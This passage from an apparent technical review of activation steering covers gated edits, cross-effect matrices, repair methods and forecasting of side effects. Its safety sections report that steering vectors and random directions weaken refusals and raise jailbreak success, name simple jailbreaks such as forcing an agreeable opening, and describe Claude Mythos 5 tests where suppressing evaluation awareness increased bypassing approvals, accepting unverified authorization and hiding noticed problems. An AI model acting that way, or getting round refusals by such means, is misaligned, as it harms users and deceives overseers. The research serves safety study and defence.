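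A ranking of tests is also least reliable when an edit causes damage in an unexpected place. Goyal and Daumé's steering against over-refusal did its damage on jailbreaks, and a ranking based on plain harmful requests could easily have put the jailbreak tests near the bottom. Running all the tests on the winning candidate is therefore essential, as it was at Facebook.

### Gates as boundaries

A gated edit can leave some requests completely unaffected. In the formula $x + g\,\alpha u$, $x$ is unchanged when $g$ is 0. If $g$ stays at 0 for a whole request, every later layer does the same calculation as in the unedited model. The team can therefore find the impact set by running the gate on its test prompts. If the gate selects 300 of 10,000 prompts, the other 9,700 answers cannot change, and the team can skip those tests with the same kind of guarantee that Rothermel and Harrold gave for code.

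This is simplest with a gate like CAST's, which depends only on the prompt. A gate that is rechecked at each token may switch on partway through an answer, so the team also has to run it on the unedited model's complete answers. If it never switches on, the edited model would have given the same answer, provided any random choices are the same, because the two models do identical calculations until the gate first switches on. Rothermel and Harrold's comparison of old and new code works the same way, with statements in place of tokens.

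The guarantee holds only if $g$ is exactly zero. Some gates produce a smooth score, and a request with a score of 0.003 still gets a small push, so it is in the impact set. The team can fix this by treating every score below a threshold as zero. If the team later changes the threshold, it has to retest every prompt for which the gate switches on or off.

The server must also keep edited and unedited requests apart, both within a batch and in any shared cache. An unedited request must not reuse activations that the server computed with the edit switched on.

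Even then, the boundary covers only what happens inside the model during one request. If the gate selects the first question in a conversation but not the second, the unedited model answers the second question after reading the edited model's first answer. Other programs may also use the model's answers, and Sculley and colleagues call them "undeclared consumers" when the team that runs the model doesn't know about them. An edit that makes answers shorter could break a program that expects a certain format, and testing the model alone would not reveal the failure.

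Gates also become harder to manage as they accumulate. Each one is a conditional branch in a live system, and ten independent gates can combine in 1,024 ways, far more than most teams will test. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They recommend reviewing such branches regularly and deleting unused ones.

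## What steering one behavior does to others

Tracing dependencies shows that an ungated steering vector can affect every behavior a model has, but researchers have to steer models and measure the results to find out how much each behavior changes. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues did this systematically by building a cross-effect matrix, a table showing how much each behavior changes when another is steered.

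### Building the matrix

The matrix covers 67 behaviors in seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They range from giving examples and showing empathy to refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues made a steering vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts and tested it on three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Behaviors that did not respond to their own vectors have a column in the matrix but no row in the main analysis.

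A behavior can appear only if the prompt provides an opportunity for it. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug is unlikely to comfort anyone. The team therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks, and borderline requests, such as a question about testing a client's login security.

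For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They steered at five evenly spaced strengths across that range, from negative to positive, and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. That makes 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model.

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The software averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so 70% for a 2 and 30% for a 3 gave a score of 2.3.

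The next step was to fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt. If $s_{jp}$ is the score for behavior $j$ on prompt $p$ when the vector for behavior $i$ has strength $\alpha$, the slope of the line is

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where the sums run over all 20 answers. The average slope over the prompts is the matrix entry $M_{ij}$. Since some vectors tolerate a wider range of strengths than others, Ong and colleagues multiply by the width of the range, $w_i$, to get the total change in score, $\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$.

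Suppose a vector's strength ranges from −0.02 to 0.02, and the average score for giving examples rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 across that range. The slope is 10 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.04 wide, so the total change is 0.4 points. A developer who steers only upward from zero would see about half of that change.

A straight line misses some effects. If steering in either direction weakens a behavior by the same amount, the fitted line is flat even though the behavior changes. Ong and colleagues found some curvature. A straight line fitted poorly in 12% to 23% of the cases they checked, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

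Testing thousands of pairs also produces false alarms. The team tested 3,432 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, and at the usual 5% threshold about 170 would look significant even if steering had no effect. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5% of the pairs it flags should be false alarms.

The scores depend on the judge model. A second judge from a different model family ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93, but agreement with a human was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings matched the judge's closely enough to meet the team's own standard on only four behaviors.

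### How many behaviors change, and by how much

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Some vectors affected many more behaviors than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The table shows some of the largest effects in that model.

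| Steered behavior | Other behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

Ong and colleagues count every significant change in another behavior as a side effect, but the strict definition excludes changes that the steered behavior entails. For example, a model that gives minimal answers has to give fewer examples, so that change is entailed. The rise in initiative is a side effect even in the strict sense, because a model can explain a policy clearly without volunteering extra suggestions. The totals of 22 to 33 include both kinds of change but leave out most effects smaller than about 0.1 points, which the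 experiment could not reliably detect.

### Elaborate or terse

Much of the matrix reflects a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Each entry is roughly a product of two numbers:

$$M_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is how much vector $i$ makes answers more elaborate, and $b_j$ is how strongly behavior $j$ responds. The product $a_i b_j$ accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix for each model. Vectors with a positive $a_i$ increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and make answers less concise and less punchy. Vectors with a negative $a_i$ do the reverse. Cho and colleagues' finding that concise answers sound less expert may be part of the same trade-off.

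The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for answer length, which they did in case the judge was giving longer answers higher scores. It accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance in the adjusted matrix. They also considered whether the 67 scoring guides overlap so much that they measure the same thing. Overlap can't be the main cause, because the strongest pattern in answers from unsteered models explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

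To estimate how many separate patterns the matrix contains, they used the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. Five equally strong patterns would give a ratio of 5. After the team put all the behaviors on the same scale, the three matrices came out between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for randomly shuffled versions.

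Because of this structure, a developer can learn a lot about what a new vector does by checking a few behaviors, such as initiative, examples and concision. Those checks aren't enough on their own, because in 43% to 50% of the significant pairs, most of the effect came from something other than the main trade-off. This was true of most effects on safety behaviors in the Gemma models but only a minority in the Qwen model, so safety results from one family of models are a poor guide to another.

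### What happens to safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built *STEERINGSAFETY*, a safety benchmark earlier called SteeringControl. It combines 17 datasets in seven categories: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviors such as flattery, reasoning, honesty about facts, and ethical and political judgment. They steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias in three models, using five methods, and measured the effects on the other behaviors in the benchmark.

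They call the unintended change "entanglement". With $y_d$ as the score on dataset $d$ and $N$ datasets outside the steered category,

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the differences stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also lets quite different changes produce the same figure. With 16 datasets, an entanglement of 10 points could mean that every score moved by 10 points, or that one fell by 40 and the rest did not change.

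Social behaviors and ethical and political judgment changed the most, whichever category the researchers steered. Entanglement on the worst-affected category exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models, but it stayed below 2% on reasoning. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so the direction of a change could also depend on the model.

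Hallucination was the hardest behavior to steer. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, so a higher ratio means more of the intended effect relative to side effects. Ratios reached 9.4 for harmfulness and 8.7 for bias, but for hallucination 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model scored below 1. Four of those scores were negative because steering made hallucination worse. Gating did not always prevent side effects, as one gated edit against hallucination still made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

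An edit meant only to make a model more useful can also make it less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to stop models from refusing harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Both vectors worked, as the changes below show.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 9% | 2% | 18% |
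| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid JSON produced, no steering | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON produced, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |

They then sent the models 400 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Both vectors increased harmful answers in all three models. With the compliance vector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 38.5% of the requests, up from 2%. It answered two more of the 100 harmless requests than before, but gave 146 more harmful answers to the 400 harmful ones. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%, although answering in JSON doesn't require a model to be less careful.

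Xiong and colleagues hypothesize that a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses. A vector that favors an agreeable opening, or the opening of a JSON structure, makes an apology less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. Steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most at the start of the answer, which is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it on its own. *Steering Externalities*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports similar losses from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

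Steering can weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that it could raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on which behavior was steered.

### Why random directions seem harmless in one study and not in another

A steering vector can weaken refusals even if it represents no particular concept. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering models in random directions raised the share of harmful requests they answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random directions and 100 harmful requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. At the same steering strength, Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

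Ong and colleagues found that random directions had almost no effect in their control experiment, changing scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The two experiments used different strengths, prompts and metrics, any of which could explain the difference in results.

Both teams express steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.5 to 0.75 for these averages. Ong and colleagues most often used 0.02 for Gemma-3-4B, and 7.5 times that is only 0.15. But their ordinary vectors for Qwen2.5-7B already reached 0.3 to 0.8. Strength could explain the difference if the control ran on a Gemma model, but not if it ran on Qwen.

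The choice of prompts matters more clearly. Korznikov and colleagues used requests that the unsteered models always refused, so steering could break a refusal on every request. Ong and colleagues used no plainly harmful requests. Their borderline set combined requests that have both harmless and harmful uses with requests that only looked dangerous, and steering had no refusal to break wherever the model was already willing to answer.

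The metric also hides this kind of damage, because the fitted slope is close to zero if pushing the model in a random direction and pushing it in the opposite direction both weaken refusals slightly. A rate of harmful answers that starts at 0% can only go up.

Averaging also dilutes rare failures. Suppose steering turns 4.6% of refusals into full answers, and each change lowers that response's score by three points on the refusal scale. The average score then falls by 0.14 points. If only one of the six prompt sets contains requests that the model would refuse, the average over all six falls by 0.02. The control was also small, covering six entries of the matrix with one random seed.

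The two results are most likely compatible, with random steering barely changing average behavior but breaking a few refusals in every hundred. Testing the same random vectors on plainly harmful requests and counting the harmful answers would show whether this is right. Until then, a developer who finds that a politeness vector weakens refusals should try some random vectors of the same strength before concluding that politeness is the cause.

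### Steering Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic included controls of this kind when it steered Claude Mythos 5 during safety testing. The model's system card, a June 2026 report on its abilities and risks, describes two sets of experiments. Both used steering to study the model, not to change it for users.

Evaluation awareness refers to signs that a model has recognized that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic made three vectors related to evaluation awareness and steered against each one. It also made five control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation awareness, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

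The steering strength was only 0.01 times the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, but Anthropic applied the vectors at every layer. Anthropic used 200 test scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to mention being tested.

One vector, which contrasted how an agent behaves when observed and unobserved, clearly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and increased its misbehavior. The largest increases were in accepting authorization claims it could not verify and in bypassing approval steps, while deception increased less. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer.

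Some control vectors changed misaligned behavior by a comparable amount, although they did not consistently change how often the model mentioned being tested. Part of the misbehavior may therefore come from disturbing the model at all, whatever the vector represents. Misbehavior that was almost absent without steering, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, stayed rare with every vector. Steering smaller models in random directions gave different results, but the steering strengths, models and tests differed too much to say why.

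The other experiments concerned grader awareness, or signs that the model recognizes that its work will be graded. Anthropic steered against it on coding tasks from training and measured three of the model's habits: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed instructions. All three became less common, and the automated graders gave the model's work lower scores for behavior. The substance of the solutions changed little, but Anthropic did not measure effects beyond these habits and scores, so these experiments are weaker evidence that steering had few side effects.

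### Repairing a vector

A developer can try to remove the part of a steering vector that causes the damage, but removing its overlap with the model's refusal direction (the direction in its activations most associated with refusing) works poorly. Li and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that refusals depend on several directions, so removing one known direction can miss the one causing the damage.

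They instead search for the harmful direction, $r$, and remove it from the steering vector with the same formula used to remove a direction from an activation.

The search chooses $r$ to solve

$$\min_r L_{\text{safety}}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}}(r) \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{refusal}}(r) \le \varepsilon_f$$

The first term measures how much steering lowers the probability of typical refusal words on harmful requests. The two limits keep the intended effect close to the original and prevent extra refusals of harmless requests. Whenever the search exceeds a limit, it gives that limit more weight. (Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, the same name as the earlier method for gating a steering vector.)

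They tested it with vectors for three behaviors, on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They had not used three of the jailbreaks in the search for $r$. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
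| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair undid most or all of the damage and left the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. In Llama's worst case, it lowered the rate from 51.2% to 8.3%, still above the unsteered model's 4.7%.

Using the repaired vector takes no more computation than using the original, since the server still adds one vector per token. The extra work comes beforehand, in collecting three kinds of prompts and running the search for each vector. A tighter limit on $\varepsilon_e$ keeps more of the vector's intended effect but recovers less safety. Li and Kasneci report little loss of the intended effect and few extra refusals. The repair protects only the behaviors measured during the search, so a vector that no longer weakens refusals might still make answers less empathetic.

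Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect everything at once. Their method, COAST, changes how the software applies the vector. Let $h$ be the original activation and $x$ the steered one, both scaled to length 1, and let $d$ be the target direction. The developer sets how closely $x$ must align with $d$. Many activations satisfy that requirement, and COAST looks for the one with the least collateral damage:

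$$\min_x\, (x-h)^\top \Sigma\, (x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d^\top x = \alpha, \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Ideally it would be computed from a list of every other feature in the model, but nobody has such a list. COAST instead estimates it from activations on ordinary text, which penalizes shifts more along directions that the model uses often or strongly. For example, a shift of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.09 along a direction with a weight of 9, and 0.01 along a direction with a weight of 1.

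The collateral damage score closely tracked real losses in Qwen2.5-14B, where its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. At the same steering success rate, accuracy on unrelated tasks was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition. The best change depends on the current activation, so the software has to calculate it as the model runs, which added 0.9% to 4% overhead to inference.

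Ordinary text may contain few refusals, so COAST could give a low weight to a direction that matters only for refusing harmful requests, and would then do little to protect it. Nguyen and colleagues let developers give chosen features more weight, but developers must know which ones to protect. Their experiments steered models away from refusing, so they do not show whether refusals would survive an edit made for another purpose.

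## Forecasting a steering vector's side effects before it is used

Repairing a steering vector is easier when the developer knows which behaviors it will damage. A common way to guess is to compare the vector with the directions for other behaviors, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and needs no steered answers. As a safety check, it relies on this argument:

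1. A model represents each behavior as a direction in its activations.
2. Similar directions cause similar effects.
3. Therefore, a vector with a cosine near 0 to the refusal direction will leave refusals alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. They imply that a vector close to the refusal direction will affect refusals, but a vector far from it could still affect refusals through another mechanism. Only experiments can show how often that happens, and two teams that ran them got very different results.

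### Evidence for the cosine check

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that cosine similarity predicted safety well in tests of nine vectors in each of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors represented traits such as flattery, willingness to coordinate with other AIs and opposition to LGBTQ rights. None was explicitly connected to refusal.

The researchers computed a refusal direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. They then steered each model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and sent it harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreaks: an instruction to begin with an agreeable sentence, or a ban on apologies and words like "cannot".

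Steering vectors differed in how fast the rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength. With the agreeable-opening jailbreak, a vector's cosine to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of this variation in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. With plain harmful requests, it explained 61% to 92% in all six.

Cosine similarity also predicted effects that the traits' names don't suggest. Steering toward coordination with other AIs made models harder to jailbreak, and that vector pointed partly toward refusal. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also pointed partly toward refusal, and steering with it made Qwen models refuse harmless requests more often.

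Nine vectors per model is a small sample, however, and the team's follow-up experiment counts against using cosine as a safety check. They removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which brings the cosine to 0. Steering's average effect on the rate of harmful answers shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the overlap did not cause the whole effect. A cosine check would pass these altered vectors even though they kept most of their effect on safety.

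The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that refusal depends on several directions, which fits the results of Li and Kasneci's repair. The other is that later layers may rebuild the part the team removed.

### Side effects that cosine misses

Ong and colleagues tried the same check on 46 to 51 vectors per model and found it useless. Vectors that point toward refusal should make a model refuse more, so cosine should clearly correlate with the measured increase in refusals. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. Given the sample sizes, the true correlations could be slightly positive, but probably no higher than 0.19.

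Cosine was not much better at predicting side effects on other behaviors. For each behavior, the team set aside its row and column of the cross-effect matrix, fitted a line relating cosine to side effects in the rest, and used that line to predict the entries they had set aside. Cosine explained 6% of the variation in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The best cosine variant for the Gemma models used whitening, which gives less weight to directions in which the model's activations vary a lot. It explained 21% to 23% of the variation in those models but did worse than plain cosine in Qwen. A developer can't tell which variant suits a new model without measuring the side effects that the check is supposed to forecast.

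Cosine similarity is also symmetric, since $\cos(u, v) = \cos(v, u)$, but side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Any symmetric similarity measure must get one of the two signs wrong for each of these opposite-sign pairs.

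Noise could produce some opposite signs, so Ong and colleagues rechecked each pair with a stricter test. They confirmed all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could check in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### What could explain the disagreement

Both teams steered Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, but they measured different outcomes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* counts harmful answers to harmful requests, mostly under jailbreaks. Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they averaged their refusal score over all six sets of prompts, which can hide a rise in harmful answers.

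The vectors also differed. Several of the nine pointed clearly toward or away from the refusal direction, while Ong and colleagues mostly steered everyday behaviors, such as giving examples or documenting code. If few of those vectors overlap much with the refusal direction, other influences could hide the effect of the overlap. Running jailbreaks on the larger set of vectors would help settle the question.

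The refusal direction depends on how researchers measure it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions from 11 sets of prompts that models should refuse for different reasons. The directions differed but shared a large component. With the direction for safety refusals removed, models refused almost no harmless prompts, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of some other types of request, such as incomplete questions or ones that treated the model as a person.

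Different steering vectors can also have nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular vector to the original barely changed how well it steered formality, politeness or sentiment. If both vectors have length 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 to the original. The sum's cosine to the refusal direction is also about 0.71 times the original's, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. A cosine of 0.30 would fall to about 0.21. A developer who rejects vectors with a cosine above 0.25 would therefore reject the original and accept the sum, although they steer almost equally well.

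Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random vectors also made models comply with some requests they would otherwise refuse, even though a random vector's cosine with any refusal direction is close to 0. These results justify, at most, extra safety testing for a vector that points strongly away from refusal, and a vector with a cosine near 0 still needs the usual tests.

Cosine similarity is more useful for predicting whether a vector will work at all. A vector made from many pairs of examples steers better when the differences within those pairs point in similar directions, according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). The size of the average difference seems to matter much less. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a correlation of −0.045 between that size and steering success across 50 behaviors.

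### Vectors at right angles still interfere

If overlap between vectors caused side effects, putting the vectors at right angles would prevent those side effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. They steered two models with the original vectors, then adjusted all five together until every pair was at right angles, and steered again.

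The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. Each number is the difference in a trait's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, between steering up and steering down.

| Steered trait | Own change, original vectors | Largest change in another trait | Own change, right angles | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
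| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Most side effects shrank a little but stayed nearly as large as the intended changes, and the side effect from agreeableness grew. The adjusted vectors also made the text less fluent. With the openness vector, for instance, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the shared part of the vectors helps the model write fluently.

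Some of the overlap comes from the examples used to make the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy. The researchers wrote each example to show only one trait, but some showed both. Even after they put the two vectors at right angles, hardly any examples counted as warm but not sycophantic.

### The propagation forecaster

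Cosine compares two vectors at the layer where the software adds them. Later layers transform a vector before it affects the text. In addition, the direction that causes a behavior may differ from the one that shows the behavior is present. Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that allows for both, in four steps:

1. **Collect unsteered text.** The model writes between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, and the judge model scores each one on all 67 behaviors. The software records the activations at the injection layer, where steering would take place, and at a readout layer four or five layers later.
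2. **Train a probe for each behavior.** The probe $r_j$ is a direction at the readout layer. The further an answer's activations lie along it, the higher the predicted score for behavior $j$.
3. **Fit a map between the layers.** The matrix $W$ estimates the readout activations from the injection activations.
4. **Combine them.** $W$ carries the steering vector $v_i$ forward to the readout layer, and the probe measures how far the result points toward behavior $j$:

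$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive forecast means that steering behavior $i$ should strengthen behavior $j$, and a negative one means that it should weaken it. To find $W$, the software solves a ridge regression. With $x_t$ and $y_t$ as the activations at the two layers for answer $t$, it minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - W x_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes large entries in $W$, and a higher $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. This keeps the map from fitting noise in a small sample.

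A small example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the forecasts can differ from cosine. Suppose that

$$v_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is 0.8 in either order, which suggests that each behavior strengthens the other. The map turns $v_A$ into $(0.5, 1)$ and $v_B$ into $(-0.2, 0.92)$. The probe for B reads the second coordinate, so the forecast effect of A on B is +1.0. The probe for A reads the first, so the forecast effect of B on A is −0.2. The forecaster can therefore represent effects that have opposite signs in the two directions, like those between thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty.

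The example also shows that making the vectors orthogonal can backfire. Subtracting the part of $v_B$ that lies along $v_A$, then rescaling to length 1, gives $(0, 1)$. The cosine is now 0, but the map turns this vector into $(-1, 0.2)$. Its forecast effect on A grows in size from −0.2 to −1.0, while its forecast effect on B, the behavior it should strengthen, drops from 0.92 to 0.2.

Rearranging the formula shows which overlap does matter:

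$$(W v_i) \cdot r_j = v_i \cdot (W^\top r_j)$$

To protect behavior A, a developer should compare $v_B$ with $W^\top r_A$, here $(0.5, -1)$, rather than with $v_A$. Removing the component of $v_B$ along $W^\top r_A$ leaves $(0.88, 0.44)$. The forecast effect on A becomes 0, and the effect on B rises slightly to 0.97. In a real model, this change would protect A only to the extent that the forecast is accurate.

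### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster on one steering vector at a time, treating it as new. They ranked the vector's side effects from the most strengthened behavior to the most weakened, and used rank correlation to compare the forecast order with the measured one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The main test covered the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could detect reliably.

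| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine with whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without the map $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecaster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes on activations from the steered model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

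The forecaster clearly beats cosine, but its rankings are rough. It correctly predicts which of two behaviors will rank higher in 58% to 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Copying the results of a similar vector works better, but only a team that has already measured many vectors can do it.

Part of the forecaster's lead comes from how Ong and colleagues set $\lambda$. They chose the value that worked best on the measured side effects of the other vectors. A developer with no measurements can't do this. With a fixed $\lambda$, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, and on Gemma-3-12B the forecaster did slightly worse than the probes alone.

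Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Using the steered model's real activations instead of the estimate from $W$ helped noticeably only on Gemma-3-12B. Retraining the probes on measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70, but this again requires steering many behaviors first.

Forecasts of direction look better. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecaster got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the cosine check was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, a difference small enough to be chance. The forecaster's clearer advantage is that it covers behaviors with no working steering vector, where the cosine check has nothing to compare.

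Averaging each behavior's measured changes across other vectors is a much simpler method than the forecaster, and it is better at finding the largest side effects. It works because some behaviors change a lot whatever the team steers. When each method listed five behaviors per vector, the average found two or three of the largest effects and the forecaster found one or two. A team that has measured a few vectors could use these averages to decide which behaviors to check, and the forecaster to predict whether each will increase or decrease.

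The forecaster can also help a developer choose between candidate vectors. The length of $W v_i$ estimates how much a vector disturbs the model overall. Ranking vectors by this length gave correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with their total side effects. Some vectors allowed stronger steering than others, and adjusting for this reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

None of these forecasts gives a calibrated estimate of how large a side effect will be. A developer may learn that refusals are likely to weaken, but not whether the score will fall by 0.1 points or by a whole point. The experiments covered models with at most 12 billion parameters, and both the probes and the measured effects depend on an AI judge. When Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviors, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

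Results for safety are also weak. On the four core safety behaviors, the correlation was about 0.18 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, and a ranking of only four items is very noisy. These forecasts are too inaccurate to justify skipping a safety test.

### When strength changes the effect

The forecaster assumes that effects are linear in the steering vector. Doubling the strength should double every side effect, and two vectors together should have the sum of their separate effects. Hewitt built counterexamples to both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026).

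Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, it steers the model toward writing with negative sentiment and not toward the other three tasks. A linear forecast can't represent this, because changing the strength multiplies all the predicted effects by the same number and leaves their order the same.

The other experiment produced two vectors that each steer for their own task, but adding them together steers for an unrelated third task. If neither vector alone affects the third task, a linear forecast of their combined effect on it is also zero.

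Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusted their numbers step by step to produce the odd behavior. The experiments therefore prove that such vectors exist but don't show how common they are. A defender of linear forecasts could object that difference-of-means vectors are more natural. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" well enough to settle this, and that trained vectors often steer better. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

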